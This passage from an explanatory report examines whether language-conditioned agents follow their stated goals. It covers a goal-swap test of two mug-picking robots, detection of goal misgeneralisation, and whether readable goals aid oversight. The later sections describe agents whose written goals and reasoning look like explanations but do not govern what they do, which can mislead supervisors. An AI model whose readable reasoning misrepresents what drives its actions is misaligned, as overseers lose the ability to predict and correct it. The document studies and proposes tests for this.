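| Faithful label | "Pick up the blue mug" | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| Unfaithful label | "Pick up the red mug" | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfaithful label | "Pick up the blue mug" | 88 | 6 | 6 |

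The two robots look equally good if only the red goal is tested. A simple way to measure the difference is to compare how often each robot takes the blue mug when told to with how often it does so when told to take the red one. The gap is 90 − 3 = 87 percentage points for the faithful robot and 6 − 3 = 3 for the other, which could easily be chance. The mutual information between the goal and the mug taken shows the same difference. It is about 0.73 bits for the faithful robot and less than 0.01 for the other, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally likely goals.

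The change in behaviour has to match the change in goal. If the second robot had knocked both mugs over when its goal was the blue one, the goal would have affected its behaviour without controlling which mug it took. Jiang and colleagues' robots reacted to unrelated sentences in roughly this way. A robot that takes neither mug in most attempts may just be bad at picking up blue mugs, so the agent should first show that it can achieve both goals.

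The test is best at finding policies that ignore their goals. The other problems need an additional check:

| Problem | Result of changing only the goal | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentence | Behaviour changes, perhaps not as the observer expected | Observers write down their predictions beforehand |
| Faulty success check | Behaviour changes, but the outcome is wrong | Comparing the agent's records with an independent check |
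| Ignored goal | Behaviour stays about the same | Nothing further needed if the agent can achieve both goals |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Behaviour may change correctly in familiar scenes | Keeping the goal and changing the scene |

To detect goal misgeneralisation, an observer needs the reverse experiment, in which the goal stays the same and the world changes. If the red mug was always on the left in training and the blue one on the right, a robot that has learned "left" and "right" instead of the colours will pass the first test perfectly. It will reach for the wrong mug once the two are swapped.

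### Do readable goals make agents easier to oversee?

The main argument for language goals is that people can act on them. A supervisor who sees "throw stones at the minotaur" can object before the student wastes a week training on it, without knowing how the network works. The goal-swap test is also easier to run with sentences, since anyone can write "blue" instead of "red", whereas a RIG user needs a picture of the desired scene. For some agents, the text clearly affects behaviour. On the simulated island, deleting particular skills from three agents' notes changed how they carried out the tasks that used those skills.

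The argument against trusting a goal written in language is that it looks like an explanation even when it has no influence on what the agent does. Few people would assume they understood an agent because its skill number was 7, so they would watch what it did, but they would feel less need to watch an agent told to "pick up the blue mug". The robots in the goal-swap experiment succeeded nearly every time on the usual instructions, so anyone who gave them only those would have thought they were obeying. The risk is greater with written reasoning, which contains more plausible detail and is harder to check.

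The experiments show that an agent's readable goals and reasoning can be wrong, but they don't measure how often people wrongly trust them. The evidence that language helps people oversee agents has a similar gap. Mu and colleagues illustrate their readable curriculum with two tasks, but don't test whether it helped anyone predict the student's behaviour. An observer can predict a robot arm's movement better from a coordinate that controls it than from a sentence that has no effect on it.

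An experiment with human observers could measure both effects. Participants would see a scene and a goal, predict what the agent will do, and rate how sure they are. Some would see the goal as a sentence and others as a coordinate or a picture. In each group, some of the agents would ignore their goals. If language helps, people who read sentences should make better predictions about the agents that follow their goals. If it also leads to misplaced trust, they should be more confident than the others in their wrong predictions about the agents that ignore their goals.
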